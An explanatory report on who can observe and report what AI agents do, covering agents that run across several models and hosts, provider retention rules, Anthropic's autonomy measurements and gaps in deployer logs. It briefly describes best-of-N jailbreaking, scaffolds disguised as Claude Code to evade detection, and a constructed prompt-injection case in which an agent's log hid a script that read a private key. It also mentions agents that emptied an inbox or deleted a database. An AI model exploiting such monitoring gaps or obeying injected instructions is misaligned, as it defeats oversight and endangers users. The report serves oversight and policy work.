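# Who can report what AI agents do: coverage gaps across third-party scaffolds and open-weight models

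## What is agent activity reporting, and who takes part in a single agent run?

Agent activity reporting means giving the public or an authority aggregate figures on what AI agents did and how independently they acted. An AI agent is a system in which a model, working in a loop, chooses actions that software tools then carry out. Several parties usually build and run a single agent. One company trains the model, another may run it on its computers, someone else writes the software around it, and another party puts the agent to use. Each holds part of the record of what the agent did, so who can report on an agent depends on who takes part in running it.

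Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer and waits, an agent works in a loop. It takes a step, receives the result and uses it to choose the next step, until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of someone who wants the receipts from a business trip filed as expenses. The agent transcribes the photograph of each receipt, identifies the vendor and the amount, categorizes the expense and submits it through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent can pause and ask whether to look up the expense policy before it tries again.

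A tool call is a model's request for a tool to act, such as by reading a file, running a command, or sending a message. A model on its own only produces output, so it needs software called a scaffold to carry out these requests. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of available tools, carries out its calls, returns the results, and shows the user a prompt when an action needs approval. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines scaffolding as any method that structures the calls to an AI system so that it can better pursue goals. Anthropic calls much the same layer a "harness". An agent run, or session, consists of all the tool calls and pauses from the start of a task to its end. Some agents hand parts of the work to subagents that operate in parallel, and the subagents' calls belong to the same run.

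Definitions of "agent" differ, so a published number of agents means little without the definition behind it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of agents that employees run without their employer's approval, includes any software that reaches a model, turns its output into actions in a loop and has tools, even a script of a few dozen lines. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes only products that pass several tests, one of which is that they can reliably make at least three tool calls on their own. Counting tool calls avoids part of this problem, because both the script and the product make them.

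An activity report would give a few aggregate figures for a stated period: the number of runs, how long they lasted, the share of actions a person approved, and the share that could not be undone. Anthropic has published figures of this kind for its own models. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions in a sample from the company's public interface appeared irreversible. Chan and colleagues explain why aggregates matter with the example of an agent that a company uses over years to screen, interview and hire staff. A bias in the agent's choices may become visible only across many decisions.

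An incident report, by contrast, describes one event in detail after something has gone wrong. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, proposes that security incident reports record, among other things, the agent's memory, the tools it used, the autonomy it had and the autonomy it could have had. Few such accounts reach the public. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government analysis, calls real-world data on agent failures scarce, and it cites posts on X for its examples of an agent that emptied an inbox and another that deleted a production database. Even a full set of incident reports would not show how often agents did the same work. Fifty deleted databases in a year would be a much higher failure rate if agents had worked on databases a thousand times than if they had done so a billion times, and only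 activity figures can supply that total.

### One run from start to finish

The following run is invented, numbers included, though every arrangement in it is on sale.

A company sells invoicing software, and a customer complains that totals in Swiss francs are slightly wrong. One of the company's programmers opens a coding agent in her editor and describes the fault. The company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. (Chan and colleagues instead use "deployer" for the business that runs an AI system and serves it to users.) The agent's scaffold is an extension she installed from a third party, the scaffold maker, which trains no models of its own.

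The scaffold starts in planning mode with a closed model, one whose developer does not release the trained parameters. The invoicing company buys access to the model from a cloud reseller rather than from the developer. The reseller runs the model on its own machines and adds the cost to the company's monthly cloud bill. This makes the reseller an inference host, a party that runs a model and answers requests to it. Over nine tool calls, the agent reads the code that computes totals, searches for other code that depends on it, and writes a plan to a file. The programmer reads the plan, corrects a line and approves it.

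The scaffold now switches to an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download and run. Its developer published it months ago and plays no part in this run. A second inference host, which had no role in training the model, runs it at a low price. The agent then makes ninety tool calls, editing a file, running the tests, reading the failure and editing again. The programmer has set the scaffold to approve edits and test runs automatically, and she goes to lunch.

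When the tests pass, the scaffold calls the closed model one last time, with the plan and a short summary, and the model drafts an email telling the customer that the next release will contain the fix. She has left email on manual approval, so she reads the draft and approves it. The company's email service, a tool provider, delivers it. The run has taken an hour and a half and a hundred tool calls.

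| Party | Part in the run | Tool calls that pass through its systems |
|---|---|---|
| Invoicing company (deployer) | Sets the task, approves some actions | 100 |
| Scaffold maker | Wrote the software that runs the loop | None, unless the scaffold sends usage data back |
| Closed model's developer | Trained the planning model | None, because the reseller runs it |
| Cloud reseller | Hosts the planning model | 10 |
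| Open-weight model's developer | Trained and released the second model | None |
| Second inference host | Runs the open-weight model | 90 |
| Email service (tool provider) | Delivers the message | 1 |

The reseller received only ten steps because the scaffold sent a summary with the final request instead of the whole history. A request to a model normally includes the conversation so far. If this one had, the reseller would have received the other ninety steps as text.

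Real products support this division of labour. Cline, an open-source coding agent, has a planning mode, which it says can read a whole codebase without changing it, and an acting mode that edits files and runs tests. SambaNova, a company that hosts models, publishes a *Cline integration guide* that tells users to choose a Claude or GPT model for planning and a cheaper model on SambaNova's own service for acting, where the 50 to 200 turns of editing and testing take place. SambaNova has an interest in that advice, and the option to use two models is off by default. Both models can also come from the same developer. *Plan/Act model usage patterns in Cline* (Baumann, 2025) covers a week of usage and reports that the most common mixed pairing, at 25.3% of mixed use, was two Claude models. Users might still choose another developer's model for the routine work because of price. Baumann lists a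 million output tokens (the fragments of text in which models write) at $75 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.84 for DeepSeek Chat v3.

Neither host could complete an activity report for the invented run from its own records. The reseller receives nine calls, then one more after a gap, and cannot be sure that they belong to a single task. The second host receives ninety calls but sees neither the start nor the end of the run. Neither host can therefore measure the run's length. A person approved two of the hundred calls individually, but she did so on her laptop, which sent her clicks to nobody else. The email, the run's only irreversible action, passed through the reseller and the email service, so the second host, which handled most of the work, has no record of it.

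The approval figure is also hard to locate because autonomy depends on the user and the product as well as the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. It grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. In the run above, the programmer was an approver for the plan and the email, and less involved than even an observer for everything between. Neither model's properties fixed these roles. The models could stop to ask questions, the scaffold's defaults determined which actions needed a click, and she changed those defaults. Anthropic's study of its own agents also concluded that model, user and product jointly produce an agent's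 autonomy. A record kept by any one of them therefore holds only part of it. Even the log on the laptop would omit the colleague who reviews the corrected code the next morning.

### Routes from an agent to a model

The invented run used two routes to a model. Canale and Soulis catalogue the full set, which reduces to five:

- The provider's own interface. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral runs its own model and sells access to it, which makes it a model provider. Developer and inference host are then the same party.
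- Cloud resale. A cloud platform sells access to a developer's model, as Azure OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock do, at an address under the customer's own name.
- A gateway, or router. A service such as OpenRouter passes requests from many customers to many hosts. The agent's traffic goes to the gateway, whichever model finally answers.
- A host of open weights. Companies such as Groq, Together AI and Fireworks AI run downloadable models for paying customers.
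- Self-hosting. The deployer runs an open-weight model on hardware it controls, with a program such as Ollama or LM Studio. If the model sits on the same machine as the agent, requests to it never touch the network.

Routes can also be chained. Many companies run their own proxy between their staff and outside services, which is also called a gateway, though it serves only one customer. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway* describes this setup for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each programmer signs in to the gateway with a personal credential, and the gateway forwards every request under a single company credential. The company can tell which programmer sent a request, but the provider receives them all under one shared account. An administrator can also redirect the traffic from Anthropic's interface to Amazon, Google or Microsoft without changing anything on the programmers'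 machines, so a programmer may not know which host answered.

Changing the route takes little effort. Canale and Soulis observe that most agents let the user do it by setting one environment variable, a named setting that a program reads when it starts. Anthropic documents ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, for example, for pointing Claude Code at a gateway. According to its manual page *Providers*, OpenCode, another coding agent, supports more than 75 providers as well as local models, and users can overwrite any provider's address in a configuration file. Although Anthropic does not support using Claude Code with other developers' models, and a new host usually means a new account and key, a user can choose the route separately for each run or, as with the Swiss francs, choose twice within one run.

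Users can make that choice to save money, and most have no need to hide anything. Docker's *Model Providers*, documentation for an agent-building tool, lists gateways, cloud resale and local models side by side. It recommends expensive models for complex reasoning and cheaper or local ones for routine tasks. Routine tasks account for most tool calls, so following this advice can move most of an agent's activity away from the company that made its most capable model.

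### Three states of activity

Reporting rules name the parties that must report. Under any given rule, each tool call is in one of three states:

- covered: a party with a duty to report sees the call;
- seen without a duty: a party other than the deployer sees the call, but the rule binds nobody who does;
- deployer-only: the deployer alone sees the call, and the rule does not bind the deployer.

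A coverage gap is any call that is seen without a duty or deployer-only. Which state a call is in depends partly on the rule. If a rule binds only model developers, for example, the developers of both models the invoicing company uses must report. But the closed model's developer received none of the ten planning and email calls, because they went to the reseller, and the open-weight model's developer received none of the other ninety. All one hundred calls are therefore seen without a duty, and coverage is zero.

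Small changes in how the company accesses the models would change the coverage, even if the programmer, the fault and the corrected code stayed the same. If the company had bought the closed model directly from its developer, ten calls would be covered. That is 10% of the run by tool calls and probably far more by spending, since the closed model is more expensive. If the company had also moved the open-weight model to a server in its own office, the other ninety calls would be deployer-only.

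Some calls pass through a company other than the deployer that has no duty to report them. This gap needs a legal remedy, and a legislator can extend the reporting duty to that company. The duty would have to cover what the company records as well as what it reports, because the company may not keep the data. Chan and colleagues point out that whoever runs a system can in principle access its inputs but may choose not to store them out of respect for users' privacy, and that cloud companies sell some business customers terms under which they log nothing.

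For deployer-only calls, there is no second party who could be required to report. The deployer can report on itself, or others can look for traces outside the model. Chan and colleagues suggest two places to look: the companies that rent out computing power, which can notice very large deployments, and the providers of tools, which could refuse requests from agents that carry no identifier. Each would see only part of what agents do. If a self-hosted agent sends an email, the email service still has the message, but no outside party has a record of the agent's edits to local files. An agent that uses a website as a human visitor would can also avoid the interface where a provider might check for an identifier. The invoicing company would probably answer a questionnaire truthfully, but self-reporting does not address another case Chan and colleagues consider, a malicious actor who builds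 an agent from downloaded parts so that the authorities will not detect it.

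## What can a model provider see of agents built on its model?

A model provider receives every request that agents send to the models it hosts, so it can observe the agents of thousands of customers at once, but it sees only part of what each agent does. A request usually contains the customer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), a list of tools, and the conversation so far, including any text that earlier tool calls returned. The provider sends back the model's next tool call, which the customer's software usually carries out on machines the provider cannot inspect.

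Anthropic's developer documentation page *API and data retention* lists the tools that run commands, edit files and operate a computer's screen as "client-side", meaning that they run in the customer's environment. Anthropic runs a few tools itself, including the containers in which Claude can execute code, and for these it handles both the request and the action. It learns the outcome of a client-side tool only if the customer's software sends the result back in another request. In the invented run about Swiss francs, the email was the last step, so a provider hosting the planning model would know that the model had drafted an email but would have no record of whether the programmer approved it.

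### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's February 2026 study gives an idea of how much a provider can learn from this position. It combined two sources. The first was Anthropic's public API, which thousands of customers use to build their own agents. Anthropic could not tell which API requests belonged to the same run, so it analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls one at a time. The second was Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, where the company could follow whole sessions. Claude did most of the classifying for both sources because privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data.

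Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Because the rise was smooth across several model releases, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that users were also trusting the tool with more ambitious work. The figure declined somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. A change in the mix of users can shift the percentile even if nobody changes how they work.

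Anthropic also found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching for trouble. But Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the shift may come from people changing a setting they never wanted. The heaviest users are also unusual, because the sample includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

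Anthropic had whole sessions, so it could count how often the agent stopped on its own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

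Anthropic could make none of these measurements on the sample from the public interface, so it had Claude estimate from the context of each call how risky the action was and how independently the agent was working, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters. It found that 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, with a lower share on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering.

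These figures are shares of a sample, and the post gives no total for the whole interface, so nobody could use them to calculate a failure rate from a count of accidents.

### Which way the errors run

The true share of actions that some person checks could be higher or lower than 73%. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that a call had no person behind it, but it sometimes detected a person where there was none. For example, a message from a human may appear in a request only because the agent is moderating or analysing it. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound. But it also acknowledges that a person may review an agent's work later without this appearing in any request, as the colleague in the invented run did the next morning. So 73% is an upper bound only on the human involvement visible in requests.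 The 80% figure also misses safeguards that don't appear in requests, since a customer can restrict an agent's permissions without mentioning it to the model.

The highest risk estimates are probably too high. Anthropic cannot tell production use from tests, because a rehearsal and a real action can produce identical requests. The cluster with the highest average risk, 6.0, consisted of calls to build back doors that would leak secret keys, and Anthropic believes that many such calls come from security evaluations. One of the most autonomous clusters consisted of calls to trade cryptocurrency, but Anthropic cannot tell whether any software executed the trades. If some of the apparently irreversible calls were also simulated, 0.8% overstates the share of real, irreversible actions.

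To protect privacy, Anthropic's system discards any cluster with too few distinct calls or too few customers. A task that only a few customers perform is therefore missing from the published map of risk and autonomy, however dangerous it is. Early warning would be most valuable for these rare uses.

Judging each call separately can also hide risk. Claude saw the conversation up to each call but not what came after it. If an agent reads a customer list, which is not alarming in itself, and sends it to a stranger twenty calls later, the score for the first call cannot reflect the later one.

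Sampling by tool call also gives long runs more weight than short ones. Suppose nine agents each book a table in two calls and a tenth fixes a program in ninety. The coding agent accounts for 83% of the calls but only 10% of the runs. Software's share of agent runs on the interface is therefore probably well below its share of calls. The same weighting may lower the 73% figure for human involvement, because complex tasks tend to need more calls and have less involvement from people. Anthropic presents its sample as a measure of activity volume, and the weighting is correct for that purpose, but the 73% is not the share of agents or runs with a person involved.

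The Claude Code figures also cover only interactive sessions, which Anthropic notes in its captions but does not list among the limitations. They leave out runs that programmers start from a script, with nobody at the keyboard. Those runs should be the most autonomous the product has, so leaving them out makes the product as a whole look more closely supervised than it is. Every figure also concerns only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

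### Joining requests into runs

Anthropic has difficulty linking requests, even though an ordinary request repeats the conversation so far. Two consecutive requests from a simple agent therefore share a long opening passage, which a program could use to match them. Anthropic already makes a similar comparison for prompt caching. When a customer uses this feature, Anthropic's servers briefly store a processed form of the opening passage, along with hashes (short codes computed from the text), so that the model doesn't have to process the passage again.

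Matching requests by their conversation history would still fail on many real agents. When a long run fills the model's context window, the scaffold replaces the history with a summary that doesn't match earlier requests. Subagents start new conversations. Thousands of separate runs of one product may begin with the same system prompt. The customer's account does not help much either, because a company can send all its programmers' requests through its own gateway under a single credential.

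Each kind of mistake would distort an activity report in a predictable way. If the invoicing company had bought its planning model directly from the developer, the developer might have recorded the ten calls to that model as two runs averaging five calls each, when there was actually one run of a hundred calls. If the developer merged the work of two programmers who shared a credential, it would report fewer and longer runs than there were.

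A provider can easily link the requests in an agent's run when it keeps the conversation. Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the agent's session, keeps the transcript until the customer deletes it. The message threads feature lets a customer continue a conversation without resending it, and Anthropic holds the contents in memory for at most an hour after the last use. Both help only when customers choose to use them. If scaffold makers attached an identifier to every request in a run, providers could link requests more widely.

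Anthropic's later research on use has covered products that already group activity into sessions. One Anthropic study covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a spring 2026 pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from Claude.ai or Claude Code. Neither project repeats the February analysis of the public interface.

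The pilot also exposed a weakness in any provider's figures. Outside researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read Claude's conversations.

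Providers have put more effort into connecting requests for another purpose, detecting misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Each request looks unremarkable, and the pattern appears only when a system examines them together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) announced a system that analyses a rolling window of a customer's traffic across sessions and accounts. OpenAI is testing a comparable system called Private Safety Processing, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text.

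Such systems make run statistics more feasible, but a misuse detector can group requests loosely by account or topic and ignore ordinary traffic once it has cleared it. An activity report has to identify where every run starts and ends, including the millions in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's announcement describes warnings about serious misuse and stolen credentials, but gives no figures for runs, approvals or how long agents worked alone.

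### What the provider keeps

A provider can analyse only the traffic it handles, and afterwards only what it has kept. Anthropic's two descriptions of its ordinary practice for customers who use the API directly differ. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* commits it to deleting inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions such as enforcing its usage policy. The developer documentation says that conversation content is not retained by default, except for Anthropic's most capable models. An outside reader can therefore rely only on the upper limit of about a month.

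The table sets out the main routes to Claude and what each leaves in Anthropic's hands.

| Route to Claude | Who processes the data | Prompts and outputs that Anthropic keeps |
|---|---|---|
| API, ordinary model | Anthropic | 30 days at most, longer if flagged |
| API, zero-retention contract | Anthropic | None after the answer, unless flagged |
| API, most capable ("Covered") models | Anthropic | 30 days |
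| Same models under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Anthropic | None; the log goes to the customer's own storage |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | As for the API |
| Amazon Bedrock, or Google Cloud's own Claude service | The cloud company | None |

Under a zero-retention contract, Anthropic does not store the prompt or the response after it returns the answer. If its automated safety systems flag a session, however, it may keep the contents for up to two years. A study that samples stored traffic would therefore miss all of these customers' sessions except the flagged ones, which are the least typical. Banks, hospitals and law firms have strong reasons to want such contracts, so the missing agents probably differ from those in the sample. The post on the February study does not discuss how the study treated zero-retention customers.

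Zero retention can apply even to Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* offers it to qualified enterprise accounts, and companies that use Claude Code with an API key can have it under their API contract. If such a company leaves metrics logging on, Anthropic may keep usage statistics even while it discards the text. An activity report could use such statistics without anyone storing a conversation. By contrast, the Claude Code transcripts that Anthropic makes available to organisations through its Compliance API are stored for six years by default.

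Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has required 30-day retention of conversations with its most capable models, on every platform that offers those models. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, and only a small group of approved reviewers can open one, for example after an automated flag. Anthropic says it uses the data for safety work and does not train models on it without permission. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards later loosened the requirement for eligible customers. Their logs are stored in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software analyses them for signs of misuse and sends any warning to the customer. This gives Anthropic a way to examine traffic over time, but it no longer has its own copy of the logs. The arrangement also cannot be used with Claude Managed Agents, the service in which sessions are easiest to follow.

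Cloud resale can leave the provider able to see even less, depending on the service. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Claude through two services. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes the data and applies the same retention rules as on its own interface. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS copies the model into accounts that AWS staff operate, and model providers have no access to the logs or to customers' prompts and completions, according to AWS's *Data protection*.

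For a short time, Bedrock shared customer content with a model provider. When Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. AWS's *Data retention* now lists that setting as legacy and states that Bedrock does not share content with model providers. AWS keeps traffic from models such as Fable 5 for up to 30 days and conducts any human review itself.

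AWS's own record is also incomplete. For Claude Opus 4.8 it retains nothing, whatever setting the customer chooses. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping only traffic that a classifier has flagged. Anthropic could not have repeated its February study on Bedrock traffic, and for many models AWS could repeat it only by computing the figures as requests passed through.

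### Outside tools on a Claude subscription

Anthropic's customers can also change how visible their agents are by choosing how to pay. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* distinguishes API keys, which are for software that customers build and pay for by use, from subscription logins, which are for ordinary use of Anthropic's own apps on monthly plans. A flat monthly fee is cheaper for someone whose agent works all day, so subscribers connected their logins to outside scaffolds such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source tool for agents that run continuously.

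Some of these tools passed themselves off as Claude Code. In January 2026 an Anthropic engineer announced that the company had tightened its safeguards against this, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*. Until then, some outside use could have looked to Anthropic like use of its own product. The February study draws on sessions from before that change, and the study's post does not address whether any imitations entered its Claude Code figures. Agents that run all day would most affect the longest turns, which the study emphasises.

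From 4 April 2026, Claude subscriptions no longer covered use through third-party scaffolds. Anthropic told subscribers in an email, which a user copied into the Hacker News post *Tell HN*, that they could still use their Claude login with such tools but would pay separately for "extra usage". The company began with OpenClaw and planned to extend the rule to all third-party scaffolds. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. The company's stated concern was computing capacity, but the rule also affected which usage it could distinguish.

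To charge separately for outside tools, Anthropic had to identify which requests came from them. A subscriber who paid for extra usage would have given the company a new record that a known account was using somebody else's scaffold. One who switched to an API key would have joined the general API traffic, which mixes personal OpenClaw agents with companies' products and one-off scripts. Axios reported that others were exploring models they could run on their own machines, and requests to those models would never reach Anthropic.

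Even the best of these outcomes would only have identified the tool. Anthropic still would not have known where one run ended and the next began, or which steps a person had approved on her own computer. The separate charge also gave users a new reason to disguise an outside tool as Claude Code, and whenever that worked, Anthropic would have counted the tool's activity as Claude Code's.

The rule later changed. In May Anthropic announced a monthly credit for outside tools, which Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described as a separate meter. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*, the credit would also have covered Claude Code when a script started it. The meter would have separated interactive from automated use, which is useful for measuring autonomy, but it would have combined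 Anthropic's scaffold with everyone else's. Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* stated on that date that third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits", which is hard to reconcile with the April email. An update of 7 October added monthly API credits to some plans but did not bring back the separate meter. If the June notice still applies, outside tools and Claude Code draw on the same allowance, and counting outside use depends on how well Anthropic can recognise each tool from its requests.

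## What do scaffold makers, deployers and outsiders see?

A scaffold maker is better placed than a model provider to follow an agent, because the scaffold runs the agent's loop from start to finish. How much the maker sees depends on where the scaffold runs and how its requests are routed. The deployer knows things that none of its suppliers know. An outsider, such as the owner of a website that an agent visits, sees only what happens on its own systems.

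### Two kinds of third-party scaffold

A hosted scaffold sends an agent's requests through its maker's servers before they reach a model. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, works this way. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, requests go through the company's backend even when customers use their own API keys, because Cursor assembles the final prompt there. One customer pointed the editor at a model on a private server and got answers, but the customer's network monitor showed no direct requests to the model. According to the reply in the Cursor forum thread *How to use cursor directly with only my model API?*, this is expected because Cursor's servers add the system instructions, tools and context, then forward the request to the customer's address.

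The maker of a hosted scaffold can therefore follow a run from one model to another. If the programmer in the invented run had used such a product, its maker would have received all one hundred calls in order, while the reseller received ten and the second host ninety. The maker would still have received the ninety calls if the open-weight model had run on a server in the company's own office. Under a rule that binds only model developers, those calls would then have been classed as "seen without a duty" instead of "deployer-only".

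Scaffold makers do not always keep the data that passes through their servers. Cursor's customers have some control over this through a setting called Privacy Mode. With the setting off, Cursor may store prompts, code snippets and "editor actions", and may train its own models on them. With it on, Cursor does not train on the data, and its agreements with model providers forbid them to retain it, except for conversations that trigger an abuse detector and models that Cursor marks as exceptions. Editor actions could include clicks that approve or reject an agent's step, but Cursor's overview does not mention approvals.

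The other kind of scaffold runs on the user's machine and contacts the model's host directly. Zed, an open-source code editor with an agent, can be either kind, depending on how the user pays for the model. According to its documentation, if users supply their own key for a model provider, that provider handles the requests under its own terms. If they choose a model that Zed offers, Zed routes the requests to the model's host.

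When requests bypass the scaffold's maker, the maker can learn about a run only from telemetry, the usage data that a program sends back if the maker built in that feature. Telemetry could supply much of an activity report without any text from the conversation, since a scaffold on the user's machine can count tool calls, time the run and record each approval. But users can switch it off. If the code is open, anyone can also publish a copy with the telemetry removed, and the original maker would not know how many people used the copy. The figures would then cover only users who kept telemetry on, and would probably under-represent companies with strict security rules.

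A closed-source scaffold can run on machines its maker doesn't host. Claude Code, for example, runs on the programmer's own machine, and Anthropic receives its requests only when Anthropic hosts the model.

### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer and colleagues, February 2026) surveys what makers tell the public about their agents. The researchers used AI models with web search to find 95 candidates, compared the list with earlier catalogues and consulted two experts on Chinese products. To qualify, a product had to act with some independence, change things in its environment and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be general-purpose, usable by the public without engineering skills, and show some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Thirty agents met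 the criteria on 31 December 2025: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for businesses to build agents for their own workflows.

Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its models, tools, approval rules and safety tests. Each researcher handled certain fields across all 30 agents, and a colleague reviewed every entry. The researchers used only public material and ran no tests of their own. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and four sent substantive comments.

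Staufer and colleagues also traced who controls each link between a model and its final use. OpenAI supplies both the model and the scaffold for its ChatGPT Agent and can see where the agent operates. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, supplies the scaffold for its Breeze agents but uses OpenAI's models, and its customers configure and deploy the agents. HubSpot may have only a partial view of what customers do with them, and the customers cannot inspect the model. Perplexity, a search company, has direct access to where its browser agent, Comet, acts because Comet runs inside the user's browser. None of the three companies has much control over the outside tools and websites that its agents use.

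Almost all the indexed agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, according to the researchers, but this is weak evidence that reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would cover nearly everything. Five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China, and the researchers note that Chinese developers run their own models, so the true figure may be closer to five in six. The figure also counts products, so an agent with a few thousand users weighs as much as ChatGPT. Nine of the business platforms let customers choose among model providers, and a product built on Claude may reach it through a cloud company that shares nothing with Anthropic.

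The index's selection rules matter even more, because they exclude the products whose users can most easily switch models. They leave out agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, although software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. They also leave out tools that companies build for themselves and any framework that takes engineering skill to set up. The index is good evidence about prominent general-purpose products at the end of 2025, but it cannot show what share of all agent activity runs on three companies' models.

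The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. More than half of these gaps were in safety, where 135 of 240 fields were empty. The makers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. Twelve products gave users no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they reached a limit. For many of the business platforms, the researchers could not tell from public documents whether customers can monitor individual runs.

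A maker that leaves a field blank may still have the information. HubSpot could log every Breeze run and publish none of the logs. The fields also cover only how a product works, not how much people use it. For example, a reader can learn that Claude Code asks before it edits a file, but not how many files it edited last month or how often users approved an edit.

### What only the deployer knows

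Only the deployer can establish whether somebody checked an agent's work after it finished. The colleague's review in the invented run might have left a record in the company's code-review system, but none of the company's suppliers would have received it. Business platforms have the same gap. HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, though customers can set them to start automatically and work without it. HubSpot could count the approvals that customers give inside its product, but not the managers who read the results each Friday and correct them by hand.

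Usually only the deployer can tell whether an action took effect. The agent's edits might have passed every test but never reached customers because the company postponed the release. A deployer also knows whether a system is real or a test, such as whether a database holds its actual accounts. Anthropic could not tell this from the requests it studied.

The deployer can also link the records of different vendors' agents that work on the same task. Suppose one vendor's support agent received the customer's complaint about Swiss francs and opened a ticket, another vendor's coding agent fixed the fault, and a third vendor's agent wrote the release notes. Each vendor would record one short run, and only the invoicing company's records would contain the ticket number that links them. Without that number, nobody could tell how long software handled the complaint before a person got involved, and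 a report combining the three vendors' figures would count one long automated task as three short ones.

These facts are often scattered within the deployer's organisation. The approvals are on a programmer's laptop, the review is in another system, and the person who knows the release was delayed may not know about the agent. Canale and Soulis found that employees also run agents without telling their employer. An individual who deploys an agent at home may have only the records the scaffold saves. And since a deployer sees only its own agents, it cannot tell whether its failure rate is unusual.

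### Why a deployer's log can be incomplete

Even a deployer that saves every log may not know everything its agents did. A scaffold normally records each step as the model's reasoning, the action it requested and the result. If the action is to run a script, the log shows the command and whatever the script printed, but not the files the script opened, the other programs it started or the servers it contacted. Some model providers also encrypt the reasoning they return, so the deployer sees the actions without an explanation.

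In October 2026, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues built a tool, described in *AgentSpy*, that makes a second record from outside the agent. It starts the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records network traffic and the system calls made by the agent and every process the agent starts. System calls are the requests that programs make to the operating system when they open a file, start another program or connect to a server. Recording begins after the machine is ready and stops before the tool collects the results, so the record covers only the agent's work. The researchers then reduce the record to counts of commands run, files read or written, and servers contacted.

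They compare the two records for a task in which an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. The agent wrote a few lines of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. Its log showed this as a single action, but the system-level record showed 35 connections to Crossref. In another example, which the researchers constructed to illustrate an attack, someone had tampered with the instructions supplied to the agent so that it ran a malicious script. The agent's log showed one command that finished successfully, while the system-level record showed that the script had opened a private key and contacted an unknown server.

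An activity report that counts tool calls would count either of these steps as one call, the same as reading a single file. Approval figures have a similar weakness, because a programmer who approves a script has approved one command and may not know what it will do. A report might truthfully state that a person approved every action even if nobody had looked at the actions that mattered.

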